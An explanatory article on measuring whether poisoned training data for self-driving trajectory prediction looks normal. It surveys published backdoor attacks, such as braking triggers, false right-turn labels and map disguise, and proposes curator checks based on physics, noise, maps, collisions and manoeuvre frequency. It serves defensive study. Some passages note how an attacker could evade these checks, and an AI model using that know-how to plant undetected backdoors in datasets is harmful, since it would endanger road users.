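# How to measure whether poisoned training data looks normal, with driving scenes as the main case

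## What a poisoned driving scene is, and what "stealthy" claims about it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds samples to the training set, or alters samples already in it, so that models trained on the set misbehave. The attack fails if someone finds and removes the bad samples before training, so researchers who propose such attacks usually claim that their samples are "stealthy", meaning that they pass for ordinary data.

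In self-driving cars, one target of these attacks is trajectory prediction, which uses a map and the recent motion of nearby road users to forecast where they will go over the next few seconds. The car plans its own path around those forecasts. If the software wrongly predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, the self-driving car may brake hard on a motorway for no reason.

### A clean scene

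In an example scene, a self-driving car is on a city street, and another car (the target vehicle) is slightly ahead in the next lane. The prediction model receives the recent positions of all nearby vehicles and a map of the lanes, and predicts the target vehicle's future positions. In nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, a scene usually holds two seconds of past motion (four positions per vehicle) and six seconds of future motion (twelve positions). The model is trained to match the label, which is the path the target vehicle went on to drive.

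Researchers score a forecast by its distance from that path. Write $(x_t, y_t)$ for the true position at future step $t$, $(\hat{x}_t, \hat{y}_t)$ for the predicted one, and $H$ for the number of future steps:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sqrt{(\hat{x}_t - x_t)^2 + (\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}$$

$$\text{FDE} = \sqrt{(\hat{x}_H - x_H)^2 + (\hat{y}_H - y_H)^2}$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions over the whole forecast. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. If the target vehicle stays in its lane while the model predicts a steady drift into the neighbouring lane, 3.7 m away, the FDE is 3.7 m and the ADE is about 2.0 m.

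That mistake is dangerous, but the number is fairly small. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) reports an ADE of 3.5 m and an FDE of 7.8 m for an unpoisoned model on nuScenes. Many models also output several candidate paths, and the usual scores, minADE and minFDE, count only the candidate closest to the truth. Messaoud and colleagues point out that an attack that spoils only the other candidates would not change those scores on clean data.

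### The same scene, poisoned

In one attack they tested, Messaoud and colleagues put a braking car near the target vehicle and replaced the target vehicle's recorded future with a right turn. A model trained on enough such scenes learns to predict that the target vehicle will turn right when a car brakes nearby. This learned link is a backdoor. The braking is its trigger, the input pattern needed to activate it, and the false right turn is its target response. After deployment, the attacker can brake near a victim's car to make its software forecast a turn that will not happen. The braking car can even be behind the target vehicle, where it should have little influence on what the target does.

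The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has added or altered. Messaoud and colleagues found that 5% was enough for the braking trigger to work. In nuScenes, which has 32,186 training instances, that is about 1,600 scenes, a large number for a curator to miss.

Published poisoning rates, however, can understate how much of the data comes from the attacker. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) attacked a simulated driving agent that learns from logged driving, and reported a poisoning rate of 10%. To keep the backdoor from going off by accident, they also added an equal number of near-miss scenes, in which a manoeuvre similar to the trigger gets the correct response. The attacker supplies those scenes too, so the attacker's full share of the data is between 17% and 20%, depending on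 what the 10% is a percentage of.

The threat model specifies what the attacker can see and change. In this literature, the attacker can usually add to or change the training data but does not control the training itself. In Messaoud and colleagues' work, the attacker controls neither the model nor the training procedure, and after deployment can act only by driving a vehicle near the victim. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker is a dishonest annotator. They note that nuScenes and PandaSet credit an outside company, Scale AI, for labelling, and that the makers of BDD100K used Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the scenario is plausible. The defender is the data curator, who holds the whole training set before anyone trains on it and can look at any scene.

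A poisoned sample has a clean label if the label looks correct for that sample, as when a picture of a dog is labelled "dog". Driving data is harder to judge, because how a label looks may not match whether it is genuine. The right turn above is false as a record of what happened, but a curator without the original recording may see nothing odd in a car turning right. Messaoud and colleagues require only that the substituted path be roughly drivable, so that a defender does not spot it easily.

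*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) presents the opposite case. It attacks a video world model, which predicts the next camera frames from the last few. The attack inserts an oncoming delivery rider into the four observed frames of a clip and leaves the four future frames, which are the label, as the camera recorded them. The label is therefore authentic, but it doesn't match its sample because the rider is present in frame four and gone in frame five. An oncoming rider can leave the picture by passing the car, so some of these clips might pass a careful inspection and others might not.

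### Three requirements and two metrics

One preprint record holds two papers with different methods and results, so a citation to it is ambiguous unless it gives the version. The first version is *IMPOSITION* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023), in which the trigger is a scenario that several vehicles act out together. The second presents the method published at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, as *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2024). Its trigger is the altered path of an attacking vehicle, and a further step transforms the surrounding scene as a disguise. Here, *IMPOSITION* always means the 2023 paper, and "the CVPR paper" means the 2024 one.

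In the CVPR paper, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues require an attack to be unnoticeable, effective and stealthy. An attack is unnoticeable if the poisoned model still performs well on clean inputs, and effective if the model errs when the trigger appears. It is stealthy if the poisoned samples are naturalistic and their labels seem correct.

They have numbers for unnoticeability and effectiveness. Both metrics adapt ideas from image classification, where a prediction is simply right or wrong, to a task where every prediction is off by some distance. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, in *IMPOSITION*, define them as follows:

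- Clean accuracy is the share of clean validation scenes on which the poisoned model's error (ADE or FDE) exceeds the clean model's by less than 0.5 m.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered validation scenes on which the error grows by more than 1 m.

For the success rate they do not spell out which error the growth starts from, and that matters to anyone who wants to reproduce it. The CVPR paper keeps the two thresholds and calls the metrics tCA and tASR. In the supplement to *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, the three researchers explain that they set the thresholds from the mean widths of lanes and vehicles in Argoverse, another driving dataset: a car in the middle of its lane can stray by at most 1 m without leaving it. For HiVT, one of the prediction models under attack, they give a clean accuracy of 95.30% and a success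 rate of 91.11%. (Two other tables in the supplement print the same pair of values the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

Neither metric measures sample stealth, which is how hard it is for a specified reviewer or detector to tell poisoned samples from clean ones. Both metrics come from running the trained model on validation scenes, so they don't use the poisoned training scenes that a curator would inspect.

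Suppose, as an extreme example, that one car in every poisoned training scene jumps 40 m sideways between two consecutive positions. A model could learn that trigger very well and still behave normally without it, so both metrics might be above 95%. But a ten-line script that checks speeds would find every poisoned scene.

In their supplement, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tie clean accuracy to unnoticeability and attack success rate to effectiveness, but describe stealthiness as "more of a subjective property" that depends on the application. They mention an image-similarity score for pictures and resistance to defences as possible measures. Testing resistance to defences at least exposes the poisoned data to something that might catch it, but resisting defences is a different property from looking natural to a person.

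### Three things that go by the name of stealth

Papers in this field use "stealthy" to describe poisoned samples that look normal (sample stealth), a trained model that performs normally, or a trigger manoeuvre that nobody on the road would notice. These are properties of a dataset, a model and a manoeuvre, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

The most common evidence of stealth is the trained model's ordinary performance, probably because it is the easiest to measure. Messaoud and colleagues judge how stealthily they implanted the backdoor by the model's error on clean data, reasoning that a victim who sees this error climb will get suspicious. One of their triggers, plain braking at a random position near the target vehicle, raised the clean ADE from 3.5 m to over 5 m at a poisoning rate of 30%, which they rightly call suspicious. But a curator who looks through the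 data before training can't use this check, because it requires a trained model.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai et al., 2026) uses the term in the same way and is unusually explicit about it. It defines stealthiness as passing clean validation and generation-quality checks, and assumes a defender who mainly runs those checks. Under that definition, the attack can count as stealthy even if anyone who played the poisoned clips would see the rider vanish.

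Chen and colleagues use "stealthy" in several senses, and two of their claims rest on results about the model's behaviour. They call the attack stealthy because the agent's reward without the trigger hardly changes. They also say that the near-miss scenes make it stealthier. Without those scenes, on the easiest driving task, one passing car set off a backdoor that should have required two, and the agent failed in 100% of runs. With them, it failed in none.

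Their remaining arguments concern the road. The attacking vehicles are supposed to avoid collisions and obvious aggression, and the manoeuvres are supposed to be rare. To show the rarity, Chen and colleagues searched a sample of 50,000 records from NGSIM, a set of American traffic recordings from 2005 and 2006. Two cars passing on both sides at once made up 0.130% of passing events, and the other two triggers 0.100% and 0.065%. (They reused the count of passing events as the denominator for all three, and admit that this is only an approximation.)

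Using a manoeuvre that is rare on the road as the trigger helps the attacker, because other drivers will seldom set off the backdoor by chance. But it may also make the poisoning easier to spot in the dataset. If a manoeuvre accounts for about 0.1% of passing events in real traffic and the attacker puts it into 10% of the training data, a curator who counts manoeuvres should find it heavily over-represented. The two percentages have different denominators, so dividing them doesn't give an exact multiple, but the gap is wide. Messaoud and colleagues found that triggers worked best when they relied on patterns that were rare in the data, so this tension is probably not limited to one attack.

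Chen and colleagues plotted the total reward of each training run in the poisoned dataset against its total cost, a measure of unsafe behaviour, and concluded that the triggers had a negligible effect on the dataset as a whole. They attribute a small difference in one corner of the plot to poisoned runs typically being much shorter than normal ones. That difference in length would matter more to a curator than the overall plot, because sorting runs by length is about the easiest check there is. The paper doesn't show whether the attack would escape that check.

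*IMPOSITION* also shifts what it means by "stealthy" within a single method. It says that with hand-designed scenarios "stealthiness is no longer a concern", because the trigger is a combination of normal behaviours, with no artificial mark. The optimised version first lets the malicious vehicles drive unsafely, then restricts them to realistic and safe motion, and the paper describes this restriction as adding stealthiness. Driving within physical limits is checkable and is one part of sample stealth, but a scene that meets this condition can still stand out, for instance because several cars copy each other's movements exactly.

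### What a stealth claim has to name

Sample stealth depends on who is looking, so the claim "the poisoned samples are stealthy" is neither true nor false until the claimant specifies the reviewer, what the reviewer sees, the clean data used for comparison, and the poisoning rate.

Which of two attacks ranks as stealthier can depend on whether a person or a program reviews the images. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, attacked software that finds lane markings in camera images. They used an image generator to add small patches of mud or traffic cones to the road as triggers, then ran the poisoned images through three forensic detectors, programs that look for traces of image generation or editing. On CULane, a dataset of lane images, one detector, UniDetection, flagged 2.72% of their images and 2.56% of the images from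 BadNets, an old attack whose trigger is a plain white square in the corner. By that measure, the white square is marginally stealthier. Any person would rank the two the other way, and Liao and colleagues do too, but they report no test with human reviewers.

Whether a poisoned scene looks normal depends just as much on what the reviewer sees. The four observed frames of a *BadDreamer* clip show a street with a delivery rider in it, but a reviewer who gets all eight frames can watch the rider disappear. Similarly, a reviewer of trajectory data may see the past motion alone or with the label, and with or without the map.

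Whether a poisoned scene looks normal depends on the clean scenes it is compared with. If those come from another city or sensor, they may differ from the poisoned scenes for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and a detector that picks up those differences will seem better than it is. Editing also leaves traces, which an evaluator can separate from those of poisoning by including control scenes, which are harmless scenes edited with the same tools as the poisoned ones.

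A claim with all four in place can be tested. One example would be that, at a poisoning rate of 5%, annotators flag poisoned scenes no more often than clean ones when they watch each scene from above, with its map and label, among untouched scenes from the same dataset.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Testing a claim of stealth takes a few standard measures. Suppose a detector, human or automatic, checks 10,000 scenes and flags the suspicious ones. The table gives these measures for an invented detector at two poisoning rates.

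| Measure | Meaning | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | share of poisoned scenes flagged | 400 of 500 = 80% | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | share of clean scenes wrongly flagged | 950 of 9,500 = 10% | 990 of 9,900 = 10% |
| Precision | share of flagged scenes that are poisoned | 400 of 1,350 = 30% | 80 of 1,070 = 7% |
| Area under the ROC curve | chance that a random poisoned scene gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one | independent of the rate | independent of the rate |

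The detector performs equally well in both columns, but at the lower poisoning rate a curator has to open about thirteen flagged scenes to find one poisoned scene, compared with three or four at the higher rate. Precision therefore can't be interpreted without the poisoning rate.

The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve measures the performance of detectors that give each scene a score and leave the cut-off to the user. A looser cut-off yields more hits but also more false alarms, and the ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. An area of 1 means that every poisoned scene scores above every clean one, while random scores would give 0.5. Since the area averages over all cut-offs, it can hide a poor hit rate at the low false alarm rates that a curator can tolerate, so it helps to report the hit rate at those false alarm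 rates as well.

A hit rate alone is nearly uninformative, because a detector that never flags anything has a hit rate of zero on every attack. In the lane-detection results, the three forensic detectors flagged 2.72%, 1.76% and 0.56% of the poisoned CULane images. For clean images, Liao and colleagues report only that each detector was over 90% accurate, so the false alarm rate could be anywhere below 10%. If UniDetection's false alarm rate was near 3%, it flagged poisoned and clean images about equally often and was of no use at that cut-off. If the rate was 8%, it flagged poisoned images less often than clean ones, so the two groups do differ, but in the opposite direction from the one being checked.

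Liao and colleagues report a 56.59% improvement in stealthiness over earlier methods, a figure that comes from the same column of hit rates. It is the difference between the rates at which one detector, on one dataset, flagged images from a rival attack called BadLANE (59.31%) and from their own attack (2.72%). The detector flagged images with the white square slightly less often than theirs, so the same subtraction gives a slightly negative improvement over that attack.

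## Checking that the vehicles' behaviour is plausible

Cars obey physics and mostly obey traffic rules, so a curator can test recorded driving in ways that wouldn't work for photographs of dogs. A car could physically drive a genuine path. The path also resembles the way people drive, suits the road and the nearby traffic, and appears in the dataset about as often as it does on real streets. It makes sense to check for these in that order, because each takes more data and judgement than the last.

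The braking attack of Messaoud and colleagues is a good worked example because they published the formula for the manoeuvre. They attacked Autobot, a prediction model with public code, on nuScenes, mostly at poisoning rates between 5% and 30%. Their triggers included a car inserted 25 m ahead of or behind the target vehicle, a car braking at a random position, a car that slows, speeds up and slows again, and a car that copies another car's movements. They looked most closely at a trigger combining braking with a set position. The target response was either braking or a right turn.

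### Whether a car could drive the path

The usual tool for this check is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges each pair of wheels into one, as on a bicycle, and assumes that the tyres roll without slipping, so the car can't slide sideways. The driver controls only the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ of the path, which is one divided by the turning radius. For a car with position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$, Hagenus (2024), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, writes a time step of length $\Delta t$ as

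$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}\cos\theta_{t+1}\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + v_{t+1}\sin\theta_{t+1}\,\Delta t$$

A curator has the positions and wants the controls, so the calculation runs backwards. The distance between successive positions gives the speed, their direction gives the heading, and then

$$a_t = \frac{v_{t+1} - v_t}{\Delta t}, \qquad \kappa_t = \frac{\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t}{v_t\,\Delta t}$$

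Some set of controls can be calculated for almost any series of positions, even those of the car from the previous section that jumps 40 m sideways. Without limits on the controls, the model therefore rules out almost nothing, so the check depends on how well those limits are chosen.

Hagenus limits curvature to 0.2 per metre in either direction, which means a minimum turning radius of 5 m. He limits acceleration to the range found in the dataset. This is reasonable for someone generating test cases from clean data but risky for a curator, because a single tracking error, or the poisoned scenes themselves, would widen the range. He also keeps acceleration within 2 m/s² and curvature within 0.05 per metre of their original values, which a curator can't check without the original recording.

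A fixed curvature limit is also too loose at speed. A car on a curve accelerates sideways at $v^2\kappa$. At 3 m/s, a curvature of 0.2 per metre gives 1.8 m/s², an ordinary parking manoeuvre. At 10 m/s it gives 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. Tyres share their grip between braking and turning, so a better limit covers both:

$$\sqrt{a^2 + (v^2\kappa)^2} \le \mu g$$

Here $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. A common textbook value for ordinary tyres on dry asphalt is around 0.8, which puts the ceiling at 7.8 m/s². The ceiling is lower on wet roads.

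Limits on speed and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) depend more on the street and the driver than on the tyres. For speed, the legal limit plus a generous margin is enough. Jerk has no comparable legal limit, and researchers who bound it usually derive the bound from data.

Messaoud and colleagues give the position of their braking car, in metres from where it starts to brake, as

$$s(t) = v_0\left(t - \frac{t^2}{4}\right), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2 \text{ seconds}$$

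where $v_0$ is its initial speed. Differentiating once gives a speed of $v_0(1 - t/2)$, and differentiating again gives a constant deceleration of $v_0/2$. The car always stops after exactly two seconds, however fast it was going. From 10 m/s (36 km/h) that takes 5 m/s², which is hard braking but possible. From 20 m/s (72 km/h) it takes 10 m/s², which would need a friction coefficient of 1.02. They say that they derived the manoeuvre from sliding friction, but they give no coefficient, and nothing in the formula stops the deceleration from exceeding the grip. With a coefficient of 0.8, the trigger becomes impossible above about 56 km/h.

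City traffic is often slower than that, so the friction limit may catch only a few of the poisoned scenes. A more useful check is to look for the distances the formula produces, which are in the ratio 7 : 5 : 3 : 1 over successive half-seconds, whatever the car's initial speed. A nuScenes history shows three of those distances, which is enough to search for the pattern. Real drivers stop in different ways, so hundreds of cars with the same ratio would be hard to explain. But an attacker can easily avoid this check. Messaoud and colleagues mention that an attacker could take a braking pattern from the data or record their own driving, and a recording of a real car passes every physical check.

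The false right turn has a different problem, which is that the car may speed up as it turns, while people usually slow down. The turn was made by changing only the target vehicle's sideways movement. If the forward movement stayed as recorded, the car is going 41% faster by the time it points 45° away from its original direction. This is an inference from a one-sentence description of the method, but a curator can easily compare speed with heading.

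The check also needs to cover the join between a vehicle's past and future positions. Hagenus points out that earlier attacks altered only a vehicle's observed positions, so that it might have to swerve or take an impossible path to reach its recorded future. A poisoned training scene can have the same flaw where a genuine past meets an invented label, or where an altered past meets a genuine label. Checking the two seconds of history and the six seconds of future separately will miss it, because calculating the acceleration and curvature at the join requires positions from both sides.

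### What noise does to the limits

Recorded positions are never exact, and calculating acceleration magnifies the error. Acceleration comes from three successive positions:

$$a_t \approx \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the acceleration has standard deviation $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$. The table shows the effect of a 10 cm position error at sampling rates of 2 Hz (as in nuScenes) and 10 Hz.

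| Quantity | Standard deviation of the error | At 2 Hz | At 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/\Delta t$ | 0.3 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Acceleration | $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$ | 1.0 m/s² | 24 m/s² |
| Jerk | $\sqrt{20}\,\sigma/\Delta t^3$ | 3.6 m/s³ | 447 m/s³ |

A curator can fairly easily tell braking at 5 m/s² from noise at 2 Hz, but at 10 Hz a car driving at constant speed would appear to break the 7.8 m/s² limit in about three quarters of its readings. Real errors are smaller than this implies, because tracking software smooths its output and successive errors tend to point in the same direction. A hard limit on raw 10 Hz data is still likely to flag many cars that are driving normally.

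One remedy is to fit a parabola to one second of positions (eleven at 10 Hz) and calculate the acceleration from the curve. With the same 10 cm errors, this reduces the error in acceleration to about 0.7 m/s². But the fit also blurs anything shorter than a second, including some of the jerky movements that a curator wants to find.

Slow cars need separate treatment, because the formula for curvature divides by speed. At 2 m/s, the same position error at 2 Hz produces a curvature error of about 0.25 per metre, which is above Hagenus's limit. A parked car's heading is practically random. The simplest solution is to skip the curvature check at walking pace.

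Measurement noise can also help the curator, because a path generated directly from a formula has none and may look too smooth next to the paths of recorded vehicles. No one seems to have tested this on poisoned driving data. Control scenes would show whether a detector that relied on smoothness was detecting poisoning or only editing.

### Limits on one quantity at a time

A physically possible path may still be one that nobody drives. In *IMPOSITION*, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues compare the malicious vehicles with ordinary traffic using the mean and standard deviation of five quantities over the test data: speed, and both acceleration and jerk along and across the direction of travel. Each quantity has to stay within three standard deviations of its mean, and no position may move by more than 1 m. If a path breaks a limit, they shrink the whole change to the path until it fits.

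The method comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, which is about attacks on a finished model rather than on its training data. They justify using three standard deviations by assuming that the quantities follow a normal distribution, and say the range therefore covers 99.9% of the dataset, though the correct figure under that assumption is 99.7%. Driving data is unlikely to be normal because cars mostly cruise or wait and occasionally brake hard, so the share of genuine driving outside the range could be quite different from 0.3%. The lower limit for speed can also be negative, in which case it excludes nothing. Zhang and colleagues did check by hand that the limits were physically reasonable.

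Like the threshold for attack success, the 1 m limit assumes lanes 3.7 m wide and cars 1.7 m wide. Messaoud and colleagues assume a minimum lane width of 2.8 m and a car width of 1.77 m, which leaves only about half a metre on each side of a centred car. In a lane that narrow, a car can stay within the 1 m limit and still be well over the line.

There is a bigger problem with checking each quantity separately. Suppose that the speeds of two cars driving one behind the other are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure, but close following does tie speeds together). The car in front is going 1.5 standard deviations slower than average, and the car behind 1.5 standard deviations faster. Both speeds are unremarkable and well within the limits. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the two speeds in standard deviations from the mean, and $\rho$ for the correlation. The squared Mahalanobis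 distance, which measures how unusual the pair is, is

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25}{0.36} = 22.5$$

Only about one pair in 77,000 would be that far out. Limits on each vehicle alone or on the pooled data can't detect this.

The order of events within a single path matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that their attacking vehicles kept changing their acceleration, which is rare in normal driving, even though every value was within the limits. They built a simple detector that flags a path if its acceleration varies too much. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues concede that the limits don't control how a vehicle moves within the permitted range, which can result in unsmooth, aggressive driving. Their second step therefore generates the malicious vehicles' paths with the bicycle model, which should give smoother motion, but it doesn't check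 whether those vehicles' movements make sense together.

An evaluator should also avoid reusing the attacker's limits. The first step of *IMPOSITION* shrinks the change to each path until the path passes the three-standard-deviation test, so passing is no evidence of stealth. The shrinking might even make the poisoned paths easier to detect. If the method pushes many paths as far as the limits allow, a histogram should show their values piling up just inside those limits, where values from genuine driving would thin out gradually.

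Researchers designed later attacks to meet stricter standards. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) argues that existing attack paths depart so far from human driving that a car's anomaly detection can easily identify them as hazardous. It reports success rates above 87% for an attack that targets already trained models and keeps its paths within physical constraints, and it claims these paths are much stealthier. If poisoners adopt the same methods, limits on single quantities will probably catch fewer and fewer poisoned paths.

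### Fit with the road and with other cars

A map can be used to check whether vehicles stay on the road, regardless of how smoothly they move. Messaoud and colleagues counted how often vehicles left the road. In clean data this happened in 5% of cases, perhaps because of driveways, car parks and map errors. When the target response was a right turn, the figure rose to 9% at a poisoning rate of 10% and to about 17% at a poisoning rate of 30%.

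These figures allow an estimate of how many of the poisoned scenes leave the road. If the share is $q$ and the clean scenes stay at 5%, then

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1\,q = 9\%, \qquad 0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3\,q = 17\%$$

Both equations give $q = 45\%$. The off-road check therefore has a hit rate of about 45% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which is quite good for such a simple test. If 5% of the nuScenes training set were poisoned, the check would flag about 720 poisoned scenes and 1,530 clean ones, so about a third of the flagged scenes would be poisoned.

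The off-road check fails completely for the braking response. The off-road rate was 4% at a poisoning rate of 10% and 3% at 30%, both below the rate in clean data. This makes sense, because a car that brakes along its recorded path has less chance to leave the road. An attacker who prefers right turns can also get past the check by discarding the 45% that leave the road and keeping the rest. Messaoud and colleagues recognise this when they say that the check forces the attacker to use responses that stay on the road.

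Staying on the asphalt is a weak requirement, because a false right turn can meet it and still cross another lane, enter a one-way street from the wrong end or end on the wrong side of the road. Comparing the car's heading with the direction of the nearest lane would catch many of these cases. The check needs tolerance for lane changes and overtaking, and within junctions it should accept any permitted turn.

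The next check is for collisions, especially if the attacker has inserted a vehicle, which Messaoud and colleagues warn can cause them. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a study of simulated traffic, has definitions that also work well here. An object counts as collided if it touches any other object at any time, and as off-road if it leaves the road or touches its edge. The study also explains that averaging over scenes can mislead, because one collision in a scene with two vehicles counts as a half, while one in a scene with ten counts as a tenth. It therefore also reports the rate across all vehicles. A curator should do the same, because a few nearly empty streets can dominate the average over scenes.

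A low collision rate is weak evidence that the vehicles behave plausibly. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that simulated cars can reach a rate of zero by never moving.

The reactions of other drivers are harder for an attacker to fake. When an attacker inserts a braking car into a recording and changes nothing else, the cars around it stay on their recorded paths, because their drivers never saw it. Montali and colleagues describe the same fault in simulators that replay recorded traffic, where cars appear far more aggressive than real ones because they never deviate from their recorded routes.

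If a car follows the braking car at the same initial speed $v_0$ and doesn't slow down, it covers $2v_0$ metres in two seconds while the braking car covers $v_0$, so the gap shrinks by $v_0$ metres. At 10 m/s, a 15 m gap shrinks to 5 m, and the follower would hit the now stationary car half a second later. That half second is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A program can calculate it for every pair of vehicles in a lane. A single short time to collision may just mean that a driver was distracted. But if the cars behind braking cars fail to slow down in scene after scene, somebody has probably edited the data.

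The check works only when another vehicle is following the braking car. An attacker could choose scenes where the road behind that car is empty, or simulate the other vehicles' reactions, which would require altering more of the scene.

### Other recordings of the same street

These map checks assume that the map is genuine. But the disguise step of the attack in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* alters the road layout so that the labels look right and the attacking vehicle's path blends in. If the road bends to follow that path, the vehicle passes checks for off-road driving and heading.

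But streets don't move, and survey cars often record the same one many times. If the attacker has altered the layout in one scene and another recording shows the original, the two maps will differ. A curator could place all scenes on a common city map and look for lanes that appear in only one recording of a street. This should expose the disguise, but that is an inference, because the three researchers don't compare recordings of the same place in their supplement. They test trajectory smoothing there, which they find largely ineffective, and examine the model's internal representations.

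The comparison also has practical limits. Datasets prepared for prediction often use coordinates centred on the target vehicle, so the curator may need the original files to find where a scene took place. Roadworks and map updates cause differences that have nothing to do with poisoning. If the attacker supplied every recording of a street, the curator has no independent data to compare them with.

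Comparing overlapping scenes might be an even simpler check. The nuScenes prediction task has 49,787 scenes, cut from 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds each. That is about fifty eight-second scenes per recording, so the same moment appears in many scenes with different start times or target vehicles. An attacker who inserts a braking car into one scene must also insert it into all the overlapping ones, or the car will be present in one scene and missing from another that covers the same instant. This check is also untested. It would fail against an attacker who edits the full recording before it is cut into scenes, although the poisoned scenes would then come from a small number of recordings, which a curator could also notice.

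### Realism scores from traffic simulation

Researchers who simulate traffic use scores to measure whether it looks real, and these scores seem well suited to checking poisoned driving data. The best known comes from the Waymo challenge that Montali and colleagues introduced. They define realistic traffic as traffic that matches the distribution of real driving, including bad driving. An April 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, still describes the score in essentially its original form.

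A simulator receives 1.1 seconds of a real scene at 10 Hz and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score uses nine measurements:

- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision
- distance to the road edge and departures from the road

For each measurement $j$, the organisers build a histogram $q_j$ from the 32 versions and look up how likely the values from the real recording, $z_{j,t}$, are under it:

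$$m_j = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_j(z_{j,t})\right)$$

The final score is a weighted average of the nine values over all scenes, with collisions and road departures counting double. In 2023 the best entrant scored 0.645, and cars that kept their speed and direction scored 0.287. A perfect copy of the real recording scored only 0.722, because the histograms pool values from all eight seconds regardless of timing, which spreads out the probability. Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as the practical maximum.

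This score can't be used to judge whether one scene is genuine, because it rates a simulator that can produce many versions of a scene, and a poisoned scene is a single record. A curator could reverse the procedure by generating 32 continuations of the suspect scene with a trusted simulator and checking how likely the scene's label is among them. A right turn where nobody turns right would score badly, but so would a genuine driver's unexpected manoeuvre, and Montali and colleagues note that the Waymo dataset contains few such events. The simulator also has to be trained on data that the attacker couldn't alter, or it may have learned the false turn itself.

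Comparing whole datasets is easier but less sensitive. Montali and colleagues report that measures comparing the overall distributions of speed and jerk showed limited sensitivity in their experiments. If 5% of scenes each contain one odd vehicle among many normal ones, the combined histogram will hardly change.

The score also shares a weakness with limits on single quantities. Because the histograms ignore the order of events, they can't distinguish a smooth run of accelerations from the same values in a jumbled order. Constantly changing acceleration is exactly what Zhang and colleagues found in their attack paths. Nor does a decent score require behaviour learned from people. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the challenge's 2024 edition for SUMO, a simulator that moves cars by fixed rules. (Scores from the two editions may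 not be directly comparable.)

The nine measurements are more useful to a curator than the single number. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers Waymo's score to that of nuPlan, another driving benchmark, because nuPlan mainly checks thresholds for safety and comfort, while Waymo's score measures resemblance to human driving. Someone looking for poisoned scenes needs thresholds to catch motion that no driver could control, and comparison with human driving to catch motion that is possible but that no driver would choose. For a fair comparison, the clean scenes should also contain about as many vehicles as the poisoned ones.

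### How often the manoeuvre should occur

A manoeuvre can pass all the checks above and still be far too common in the dataset. *IMPOSITION* (Pourkeshavarz et al.) requires the trigger scenario to be realistic, safe and rare, where rare means that normal vehicles are unlikely to produce it.

Some arithmetic shows why rare patterns made the best triggers for Messaoud and colleagues, and what they cost the attacker. Suppose a pattern occurs naturally in a share $f$ of clean scenes, and the attacker adds it to a share $p$ of the dataset with a false response. Of all scenes with the pattern, the share with the false response is

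$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

A high poisoning rate makes the backdoor easy to learn, but it also makes the pattern more common than in clean data. If the pattern appears in every poisoned scene and in a fraction $f$ of clean scenes, a poisoning rate of $p$ makes it $(p + (1-p)f)/f$ times as common. The table uses a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Natural frequency of the pattern | Share of its occurrences with the false response | Over-representation in the dataset |
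|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 51% | 2 times |
| 1% | 84% | 6 times |
| 0.1% | 98% | 51 times |

If the trigger is a common driving pattern, most training examples pair it with the normal response, so the model learns little about the attacker's response. The model easily learns to link a rare pattern to that response, but poisoning makes the pattern over-represented, which anyone who counts it would notice. A moderately common pattern is harder to learn than a rare one and easier to detect than a common one. Lowering the poisoning rate would reduce the over-representation but also leave the model fewer poisoned examples to learn from.

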